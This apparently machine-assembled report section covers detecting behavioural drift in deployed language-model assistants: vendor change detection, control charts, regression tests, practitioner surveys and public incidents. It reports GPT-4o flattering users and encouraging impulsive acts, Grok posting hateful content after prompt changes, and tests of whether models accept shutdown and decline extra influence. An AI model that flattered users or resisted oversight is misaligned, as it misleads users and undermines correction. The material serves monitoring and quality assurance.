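The complete replies are needed to settle disputes about a table of scores. With the individual answers, for example, a reader of FaithSteer-BENCH could find out whether the matching rows are a copying error. The calculation code is needed too, because written definitions can be inconsistent. Ding and colleagues describe their variance measure both as the variation in the improvement and as the variation in right and wrong answers, and an operating point could pass under one definition and fail under the other.

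Keeping the history lets readers verify corrections. Luo and colleagues found that all three rating files carried the same rater's label, left over from a demonstration. They corrected the labels and showed that reversing the change reproduced the original hashes, which proved that no rating had changed.

Even with the same files, a second party may get slightly different replies, because a language model's output can vary with the hardware. The two parties should agree beforehand how far apart their pass rates may be. The second party should also write some new cases from the same scenarios. If an operating point passes only on the insurer's original messages, it may have passed because the engineers had seen them.

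## Measuring drift in deployed systems

An acceptance test shows how an operating point behaved when the insurer tested it. Weeks later, customers may get different behavior even though nobody approved a change. This drift can come from the model, the insurer's software, its customers or the length of a conversation, and the remedy depends on the cause.

### Where drift comes from

The insurer in the earlier examples runs its own model, but many companies rent one. These two arrangements expose a company to different changes.

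| Source of drift | Prompt steering through a vendor's interface | Activation steering on the organization's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model | Possible at any time, sometimes under an unchanged name | Only when the organization installs new weights |
| The organization changes its setup | Prompt, decoding settings and retrieval software | All of these, plus the vector, layer, strength, inference engine, number format and hardware |
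| Users change what they ask | Yes | Yes, and this may also change how often a gate turns the vector on |
| Behavior shifts within a long conversation | Yes, as the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the input | Yes, and a vector added to every token may also cause repetition |

An open-weight model hosted by another company belongs in the middle column, because the customer can't see which weights the host has loaded.

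Changes in what users ask can make results worse even when the system stays the same. Suppose the assistant correctly resolves 90 percent of questions about cars and 80 percent of questions about storm damage. In a normal month, 80 percent of questions are about cars, so it resolves 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88 percent overall. After a storm, only 40 percent are about cars, and the figure falls to 84 percent, below the required 85. Rolling back the model would not help. The insurer would need to improve the answers about storm damage or send more of those customers to its staff.

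The insurer can distinguish this from a change in the system by resending a fixed set of messages every week and rating a fresh sample of live conversations. If only the live sample gets worse, its customers are the more likely cause. If both get worse, the system has probably changed. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models, also recommends testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one.

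The fixed set should include long conversations, since single questions would miss the loss of coherence that Herbster and colleagues found over ten turns.

### Steering vectors after a model upgrade

When the insurer adopts a new model, its old steering vector may not fit, because the new model's activations may contain more or fewer numbers. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes how to convert a vector between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, using a learned mapping from one model's activations to the other's. If the insurer has the original examples, it would have little reason to convert the old vector, because it could compute a new one directly on the larger model in minutes.

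If the new model has the same dimensions, the old vector fits and may still have some effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested this by swapping vectors trained to improve mathematics between related models, such as Qwen 2.5 7B and its instruction-tuned version. It compared the gain from the borrowed vectors with the gain from the receiving model's own. For example, if a model's own vectors raised its score from 40 to 60 and borrowed ones raised it to 50, the borrowed vectors would have kept half the gain. Most swaps kept a meaningful part of the gain.

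*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors for character traits taken from a model partway through its original training still steered the finished model. Later training seems to preserve many of the directions that steering uses. But neither experiment tested courtesy or a move between successive releases such as Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and a vector that keeps half its effect would probably fail the insurer's tone requirement.

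Further training can also cancel a vector's effect without removing the vector. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined steering that engineers had written into a model's weights. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79 percent of that edit, yet in some cases the original behavior largely returned, which engineers would have missed if they had inspected only the weights. The experiments retrained all the weights, which is the worst case for preserving steering. The paper advises testing the behavior again after fine-tuning, and prefers vectors applied at run time because engineers can recompute them.

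The steering strength doesn't carry over between models either. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) reports that activations at the steered layer had an average length of 9.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and 267 in Qwen 2.5 7B. With a vector of length 1, a strength of α = 5 adds a change about half as long as Llama's activation but only 2 percent as long as Qwen's. When steered on reasoning length, Llama worked normally only at strengths between about −6 and 8, while Qwen worked normally from −40 to 40. The insurer should therefore plan to compute a new vector and search for a new strength for each new model.

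### Compressed number formats

Organizations that host their own models often quantize the weights, storing each in fewer bits to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the weights changes every activation slightly, so a steering vector computed on the original model might no longer suit the quantized one.

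Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested whether steering vectors need to be rebuilt after a model is quantized. He built vectors to reduce toxic language on two full-precision models with about 2 billion parameters, applied them to 4-bit versions, and compared the results with those from vectors rebuilt on the 4-bit models. Reusing the old vectors never caused a statistically significant increase in toxicity, either with the standard difference of averages or with three more complex methods. The data rule out an increase of more than about 14 percent of the toxicity that remained after standard steering. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one behavior and continuations of at most 50 tokens.

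Bhandari and Wade rebuilt the vectors for each format, so their experiment measures how much the directions changed but doesn't test whether vectors built for one format work in another. Across four models, the cosine similarity between the 16-bit and 4-bit vectors was 0.945 to 0.990. Between the 16-bit and 8-bit vectors, it was at least 0.989.

Compression did more damage to some models before any steering. The table shows the share of school mathematics problems that the unsteered models solved.

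| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.1% | 90.6% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3% | 87.4% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.7% | 82.4% | 76.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 54.5% | 48.0% | 36.5% |

Mistral lost 18 points when compressed to 4 bits. In Makarov's tests, 4-bit compression alone also made the unsteered Granite model 12 percent more toxic. A company that compressed its model and checked only whether the steering vector still worked could miss both problems. It should repeat the whole acceptance test whenever it changes the model's number format.

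### Detecting a change behind a vendor's interface

A company that rents a model can't inspect its weights, but it can look for changes in the output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an inexpensive way to do this. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a probability. Some APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another) return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens.

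These numbers vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because the server processes requests from several customers together and may use different hardware each time. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Send the single letter "x" several times in each of two periods, requesting one token of output and its log probabilities each time.
2. Average each token's log probability within each period.
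3. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences to get a score, S.
4. Shuffle the responses from both periods, split them at random into two groups, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.

The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real split does. Suppose "Hello" and "Hi" have average log probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 in one week, and −0.65 and −1.10 in the next. Then S = (0.15 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.125. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.125, the p-value is 0.004, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the change.

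The researchers tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. Some alterations were tiny, such as a single step of fine-tuning. The table compares the method with two alternatives. AUC is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cost is for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
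|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

They then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model served by one provider. The observation times in this table are totals across each provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of observation | Suspected changes |
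|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **189** | **42.8** | **37** |

This is a little under one suspected change per endpoint per year. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed small changes, including at providers where they found none. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so renting a model with public weights doesn't guarantee that it stays the same.

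A detected change need not alter what customers see. If the probability of the most likely token falls from 90 to 85 percent, its log probability changes measurably, but a system that always picks the most likely token will still pick the same one. New hardware or software can also cause a detectable change without noticeably affecting the answers. In one case at Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed. The researchers attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

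The test can also miss important changes because it examines only the first token. For example, it might not detect that a provider had made long answers shorter. The test also requires log probabilities, and only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes that needs only the output text. The method sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model should always choose its most likely token. For a few inputs, called "border inputs", two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations on the server make the answer switch between them. Even a small change to the model breaks the tie. If an input produced "Hi" and "Hello" about equally often in 50 reference samples, and now always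 produces "Hi", the model has probably changed.

The method, called B3IT, sends short random inputs three times each and keeps those that give different answers, known as border inputs. It then checks five of these, three times each. On altered copies of nine open models, it reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also needed only text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Log probability tracking is cheaper than B3IT where an API allows it. Up to 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input.

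The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes occurred because the provider Together AI, according to its public changelog, had started sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who had tested prompts on the old model would have needed to retest them all.

A company that runs its own servers can compare the hashes of its weight, vector and configuration files with those in the test record. Hashes don't show how the server behaves, so the company could also run log probability tracking on its own system. This should reveal, for instance, if the server has stopped applying the vector after a software update. Whether or not a company runs its own servers, an alarm from log probability tracking is a reason to run the slower behavioral tests.

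### Measuring a change in disposition

Behavioral tests are noisy, so a company needs to know how small a change its test can detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) treats this as a problem of calibrating a measuring device. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests.

His instrument has three sets of prompts. One tests whether the model turns down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task needs, and another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two sets has 30 questions in six wordings. The third set has 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the share of aligned answers.

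The null test compares two sets of answers from the same model to the same questions. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 model settings, the two scores for declining extra influence typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance.

The smallest change that the instrument can reliably detect is

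minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

where the standard error measures the noise in a comparison. A real drift of this size has an 80 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result. For the questions about extra influence, it was about 3 points with Qwen3.5 9B when the model reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points with Qwen's reasoning turned off or with Llama 3.1 8B. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the judge, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge.

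The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests. If 35 requests can detect a drift of 14.7 points, the insurer's safety test would need about (14.7 / 2)² ≈ 54 times as many, or roughly 1,900, to detect a drift of 2 points. An assistant that almost always refuses gives less variable results and would need fewer, but still far more than 35.

Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning both models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers that declined extra influence, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

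| Harmful share of training data | Qwen with reasoning | Qwen without reasoning | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With 75 percent harmful data, Qwen seemed unchanged when it reasoned before answering, but the same weights showed 30 points of drift without reasoning. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of this drift. A company that turned reasoning off to save money could therefore expose behavior its tests had never shown. The operating point should include the reasoning setting, and the insurer should test any setting it might use.

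The same instrument provides some evidence about long conversations. Kaplan placed 100 exchanges of medical advice before each question, written as if the original Qwen had given the answers. Even when all 100 answers were harmful, the model's willingness to decline extra influence changed by less than one point. But it ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 questions, compared with none after correct advice. An insurer that scored only completed replies would miss this problem, so it should also count empty and unfinished ones.

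That experiment used one small model with reasoning enabled, and an artificial history in place of a real conversation. A study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kaplan cites, tested ChatGPT-5 twice in two months under the same model name and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. The insurer should therefore repeat its long conversations after every update, even if single replies look the same.

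No one has used the instrument on drift in a steered model. Its results come from two small models that a researcher altered on purpose. The insurer can still easily copy the null test by running its own test set twice on the same operating point and treating the difference as the noise that any real change must exceed. It should restart the server between runs, because Kaplan found that the same model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

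### Regression tests at every update

When the insurer knows that something is about to change, it can test the new version before customers use it. Software developers call this regression testing, because it looks for things that used to work and no longer do. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a version for companies that depend on someone else's language model. It has three parts:

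- **Production contracts** state what the model must do, with measurable thresholds.
- **Risk categories** group the tests by what could go wrong, and each category gets its own score.
- **Compatibility gates** block an update if any category misses its threshold, until someone has reviewed it.

The thresholds in the insurer's acceptance test can serve as the contract, and its scenarios as the categories.

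Chishti and colleagues tried the approach by hand with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login functions stayed mostly stable between versions, while tasks that required a strict output format broke more often. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test the next. The researchers suggest that the vendor made an unannounced change, but with so few runs, chance could also explain the difference. They acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and that nobody knows how many runs are enough.

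Category scores can stay the same while individual outcomes change. Abbas and colleagues propose measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions:

D = (requests with a different outcome) / (all requests tested)

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, declining or passing the customer to a person. Suppose the insurer sends the same 1,000 messages to both versions and each declines 60, so the refusal rate stays at 6 percent. But the new version declines 12 messages that the old one answered, and answers 12 that the old one declined, so D = 24 / 1,000 = 2.4 percent. Some of these changes may be improvements, which the insurer's staff can check by reading all 24 pairs of replies.

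This measure has two weaknesses. If both versions answer a question but the new answer is wrong, D doesn't change, so the insurer still has to score correctness separately. The same version can also give different results when asked the same question again. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this in a well-known comparison, now mainly of historical interest, of the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. According to Kaplan, they found different results in 2.8 percent of cases for one model and 7.0 percent for the other. They also found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 percent between the two versions. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, these were openly different versions, so the drop showed what an update could do but didn't show that a vendor had made a secret change.

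If the insurer's assistant were that variable, a D of 2.4 percent could be entirely noise. To check, the insurer should send the messages to the old version twice and compare the disagreement between the two sets of answers with D. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep both versions for this test, but one that rents its model may lose the old version on the day of the update, so it should save repeated answers from that version in advance.

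### A control chart for live replies

Regression tests work only when someone knows that a change is coming. To detect other changes, the insurer can rate a sample of live replies each week and plot the results on a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. The chart shows the normal result as a baseline and a limit that random variation will rarely cross.

Suppose that the insurer has found and approved an operating point whose replies to upset policyholders meet the tone requirement 95 percent of the time. Each week, its staff rate 400 randomly chosen replies, taking only one from each conversation so that the results are independent. The customary limit is three standard errors below the baseline:

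limit = 0.95 − 3 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) = 0.95 − 0.033 ≈ 0.917

The insurer therefore raises an alarm if the pass rate falls below 91.7 percent, which happens when 366 or fewer of the 400 replies pass. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm for different true pass rates.

| True pass rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (no change) | 0.2% | About 9 years |
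| 93% | 14% | 7 weeks |
| 92% | 38% | 2.6 weeks |
| 90% | 86% | 1.2 weeks |

If the true rate falls to 90 percent, the chart has an 86 percent chance of detecting the drop in the first week and about a 98 percent chance by the end of the second. A rate of 90 percent only just meets the requirement, so the insurer has some warning before the assistant fails it.

The chart is slower to catch small changes because it uses only one week's rate at a time. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls across weeks. Chauvin and colleagues mention it as a possible improvement to their method. The insurer could add up how far each week's rate falls below 94 percent, subtract how far it rises above 94 percent without letting the total go below zero, and raise an alarm when the total passes 3 points. Weekly rates of 93, 92.5, 93.5 and 92.5 percent would give totals of 1, 2.5, 3 and 4.5,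 so the alarm would come in the fourth week. None of these rates would cross the limit on the ordinary chart. If the true rate fell to 93 percent, the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about four weeks on average, compared with seven for the ordinary chart, with false alarms about as rare.

Using a judge model instead of staff would make the chart less sensitive, because the judge's errors shrink the measured difference between good and bad weeks. With the error rates in the earlier example, a true fall from 95 to 90 percent would appear as a fall from 91.25 to 87.5 percent. With the limit recalculated, the chance of catching this fall in the first week would be about 40 percent instead of 86. The judge can also drift if the insurer rents it from a vendor. To check for this, the insurer can have the judge score the same set of old replies every week.

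A chart of live replies works less well for safety. If the assistant gets 100 prohibited requests a month, or about 25 a week, the permitted failure rate of 2 percent would produce an average of one failure every two weeks. Changes in so small a number are weak evidence of the true rate. The insurer would do better to resend a large fixed set of prohibited requests regularly and have people read any live reply that appears to contain prohibited advice.

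### What to do after an alarm

An alarm means the result would be unusual if nothing had changed. The insurer should first check for an error in the ratings or a change of raters, then look at the fixed set. If that set still scores normally, the staff can compare the week's messages with earlier ones, as in the storm example. If it scores worse, they can check the file hashes, software versions and log of recent edits.

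If the system has changed, or customers could be harmed while the staff investigate, the insurer should roll back to the last approved operating point by restoring its weights, prompt, vector, strength and software together. Setting α to 0 is quicker, but the unsteered assistant in the earlier example failed the tone requirement.

A company that rents its model can restore its old prompt, but it can return to the old model only if the vendor still offers it. Chishti and colleagues' responses to a failed threshold include changing the prompt or workflow, testing again, and switching to a fallback. The fallback could be a second model that has already passed the acceptance test, or staff who answer the most sensitive questions.

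The insurer can then repair the fault and run the full acceptance test, including the safety tests, on cases it hasn't used before. The person who approved the original operating point should review the results and approve the new one. The record should include the alarm, its cause and the repair.

The insurer should also set a new baseline for the new operating point, using the approved test and the first few weeks of normal use. It shouldn't keep recalculating the baseline from recent weeks. If the tone score fell by a fifth of a point each week, a moving baseline would fall too, and the chart might not flag the decline for months while the assistant fell below its requirement.

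## What practitioners and incident reports say about current practice

Acceptance tests, control charts and regression tests take planning and many hours of human rating. Interviews and surveys suggest that most organizations test much less formally. Participants in these studies describe their own work, so their answers are better evidence of why teams work as they do than of how common each practice is.

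### Why most teams steer with prompts

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 builders of agents, which are systems where a language model carries out a task in several steps. The main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 20 teams, 14 used models without any fine-tuning. Five fine-tuned on examples, three of them only for some clients, and one used a model trained by trial and error. In the survey, 79 percent of those who answered said people wrote the system prompt, often with help from a language model. Nine percent used software that optimizes prompts automatically.

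Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, which helps explain why so little evidence exists about activation steering in production.

The teams preferred prompting partly because fine-tuning takes more work and would have to be repeated whenever the underlying model changed. Prompts can stop working after an upgrade too. One team kept an old model running alongside the new one because newer models could break its agent.

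Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, heard similar reasons from five practitioners building products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-center conversations. One had considered a separate filter for attacks but put the safety rules in the system prompt, because a filter would slow the replies and a prompt was quick to update. Another, however, spent two months doing nothing but adjusting prompts and eventually had to settle for the accuracy they had reached.

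Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as estimates for the whole industry. They recruited many participants through their professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. About half of the surveyed systems served a company's employees, who can report a bad answer to a colleague. An insurer's customers are less forgiving, so its assistant needs more testing than a typical system in this survey.

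### How teams test

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* between February and May 2025. The practitioners worked at organizations ranging from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies, and most built products on models they accessed through a vendor's interface. The table shows how many described each practice.

| Practice | Practitioners, out of 19 |
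|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| Turning impressions into explicit criteria | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Making their tests reusable | 11 |
| Documenting methods for colleagues | 6 |

In a vibe check, someone tries a few messages and judges whether the replies feel right. Some people do this methodically. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether each line sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded marks out of ten in a large spreadsheet. Only three of the 19 used judge models.

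Collecting user feedback was the most common practice, but several practitioners doubted the value of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. One who worked on legal research pointed out that an answer can be wrong in several ways, and the team can't tell which from a thumbs-down.

One practitioner in Lee and Kahng's study described three developers who spent an hour or two sending a chatbot about 100 queries. If the results looked good, they approved the prompt. Even if all 100 queries were independent and none failed, this would rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent. The developers also wrote the queries themselves, and customers may ask different things. Another practitioner said full human review was feasible only about once a month, so most prompt edits went ahead on a quick impression.

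Pan and colleagues report that 74 percent of respondents used human review, 52 percent used judge models and 42 percent used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the figures show only which ones they used, although the paper describes teams as relying primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 people answered the question, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 57 to 86 percent for the share using human review.

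The interviewed teams that used judge models always combined them with human review. Pan and colleagues describe a version in which the judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts check the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. This saves time, but a bad response that the judge approves with high confidence reaches an expert only if it is in the sample.

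Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. A company that tests this way discovers many faults only after customers have encountered them.

Two other surveys found similar habits. Van der Maden and colleagues report on a study at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, which had 332 survey responses. It found that teams spent 77 percent of their testing effort on manual work and that only 36 percent had proper evaluation mechanisms. *AlphaEval* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, includes a survey of 27 AI product companies. Seventeen had little confidence that model updates improved their products, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and seven had no explicit criteria. The benchmark's developers had an interest in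 finding a need for it, but their results are consistent with the other studies.

### Why results often don't show what to change

Seventeen of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study had trouble turning test results into improvements. The researchers call this the results-actionability gap, and they trace it to vague feedback and to systems with many interacting parts.

One team showed its training chatbot to a range of people, and a young Black woman found it patronizing. The team accepted the criticism but didn't know whether to change the tone instructions, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Numerical scores can be just as hard to act on. Another practitioner said a score of 4.6 out of ten didn't help much unless they knew what had caused it.

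A third practitioner measured groundedness, the extent to which the source documents support an answer. When she asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was to watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product. The insurer avoids this problem by setting its pass marks and the consequences of failure in advance. But a failing score only shows that the insurer can't deploy the assistant, and the engineers still have to find the fault.

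Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. They also suggest writing down each component's most likely failure, how the team would detect it and what the team could adjust. One practitioner listed outcomes to prevent, derived requirements from the list, and linked every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed.

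Changing one thing at a time can mislead engineers when two changes interact. Suppose the insurer adds an instruction to keep replies short and a courtesy vector in the same week, and the rate of correct resolution falls from 90 to 83 percent. Removing only the instruction raises the rate to 89 percent, so an engineer might blame the instruction. But removing only the vector also raises it to 89 percent. Only a test of all four combinations shows that each change alone lowers the rate by one point, while the two together lower it by seven.

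Lee and Kahng built a tool that turns each failure into reusable test cases. When a developer marks a reply as wrong, the tool has them enter a reason, generates similar messages to check whether the problem is general, and suggests a prompt edit. It adds all the examples to a growing test set and reruns the set after each edit. In a 16-person experiment, this workflow led to larger test sets and more specific prompts than a simpler tool did. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts through months of work on a real product.

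Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary response to the way language models behave, and that researchers should help teams do them systematically instead of replacing them. Vibe checks can reveal problems that nobody has written a test for, but the results depend on who does the checking. The team with the training chatbot, for example, hadn't found it patronizing until someone else tried it. The insurer could use vibe checks to discover new requirements and an acceptance test to decide whether the assistant meets them.

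The researchers recruited participants largely through professional networks, which probably favored people interested in evaluation. Teams that had given up on testing may not have volunteered. The researchers also relied on interviews and did not observe participants at work.

### Which qualities practitioners name

In August and September 2025, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 people at a government technology center, a research institute and a large industrial company to validate their list of quality attributes. They asked which properties of machine-learning models the participants usually tested, or should test, and received 128 answers.

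Accuracy and closely related measures made up about 19 percent of the answers. The next most common were inference quality, latency (the delay before a response) and bias, at about 6 percent each. Only two answers mentioned drift. Because the question covered what people should test as well as what they do test, actual testing for drift may be even rarer. But people answering an open question list what comes to mind, so some may test for drift without mentioning it.

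Of the participants, 54.4 percent were unfamiliar with quality attributes or had only read about them. When shown the full list, participants rated many attributes as important, with reliability, testability and deployability among the highest. This suggests that a checklist can remind people of qualities they wouldn't name unprompted. Participants disagreed most about attributes concerning fairness and harm, which also received the most "not important" ratings. They considered resistance to malicious use the hardest attribute to test, which is a concern for the insurer because its safety requirement includes disguised requests.

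All 22 participants agreed that considering such attributes helps a team find problems before production. This is weak support for the list, because its developers invited the participants and asked the question themselves. The sample is also so small that one person's answer changes a percentage by more than four points.

### Incidents that became public

Companies' reports on their own failures give dates and details that surveys lack, but they are a biased sample because the public usually hears about a fault only when it is conspicuous. A chatbot that becomes slightly less courteous probably won't make the news the way one that praises Hitler does. Companies also don't publish how many prompt changes caused no trouble, so these cases can't show how often steering fails.

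The incidents in this section involve three companies. xAI explained two failures of its chatbot Grok, as reported in VentureBeat and in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). OpenAI described a faulty model update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anthropic reported on its Claude models in *Model output quality* (2025) and on its programming tool Claude Code in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

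| Product and date | What changed | Kind of change | Who noticed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Further training made the model flatter users | Training | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | About 5 days |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone edited the system prompt without approval | Prompt steering | Users | Several hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | A software update restored old instructions | Prompt steering, through a software fault | xAI, by its own account | 16 hours |
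| Claude, August–September 2025 | Two bugs lowered the quality of answers | Infrastructure | Anthropic, with help from users | 30 and 10 days |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning | Operating setting | Users | 34 days |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning | Software | Users | 15 days |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Anthropic added a length limit to the prompt | Prompt steering | Anthropic, while investigating user complaints | 4 days |

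None of these cases involved activation steering.

### Two failures of Grok's prompt

Grok answers questions on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, someone changed its system prompt to require a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an account of the supposed genocide. Users noticed the problem, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, and it stopped within hours.

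xAI required a review of prompt changes, but it said that this change had circumvented the review. It didn't say who had made the change or how. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February. An organization can make its review harder to bypass by having the server refuse any prompt whose hash isn't in the record of approved operating points.

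xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. This time, xAI's statement blamed a software update that had unexpectedly added outdated instructions to the prompt. A review of edits to the prompt file might not have caught this, because the instructions came from another part of the software. The statement doesn't name any test that the update had passed.

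To find the cause, xAI removed instructions from the prompt, a method called ablation, and identified three lines. One was an instruction to Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. xAI concluded that this led Grok to follow the hateful tone of earlier posts when it should have refused or answered responsibly. The case resembles the experiments in which steering for one purpose weakened refusals, although here the cause was a prompt. An insurer that tells its assistant to match the customer's tone should therefore test how the assistant replies to abusive messages.

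Outsiders can't fully check xAI's explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that instruction on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It may have contributed to the offensive posts, along with the outdated instructions.

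The published prompts may be incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the published history. A company should therefore record the complete text that the model receives after the software assembles it, as well as the file that engineers edit.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT overly agreeable. OpenAI said that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

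OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, and the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch.

The A/B test couldn't be expected to catch this fault, because people often like being flattered. The insurer could make the same mistake by judging its assistant on customer satisfaction alone. Policyholders who haven't yet received a decision may give high ratings to an assistant that tells them their claims will succeed.

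OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Prompt steering was useful because it was faster than replacing the model, but it also created a new operating point, which OpenAI kept only until it could return to the old version.

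OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when the metrics look good and the evidence is a tester's judgment. In this case the testers' doubts were justified. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so the case doesn't show how much weight such doubts deserve. A reasonable response to such a doubt is to delay the launch and write a test for the suspected problem.

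### Anthropic's serving faults and a length limit

In August and September 2025, two bugs lowered the quality of some Claude answers. Anthropic said one had affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for about a month, and that detailed reports from users had helped it find the bugs. Anthropic didn't say in the status record which of its checks the bugs had passed. A deployer that compared its prompts and settings with its approved versions would have found no difference, because the change was on Anthropic's servers.

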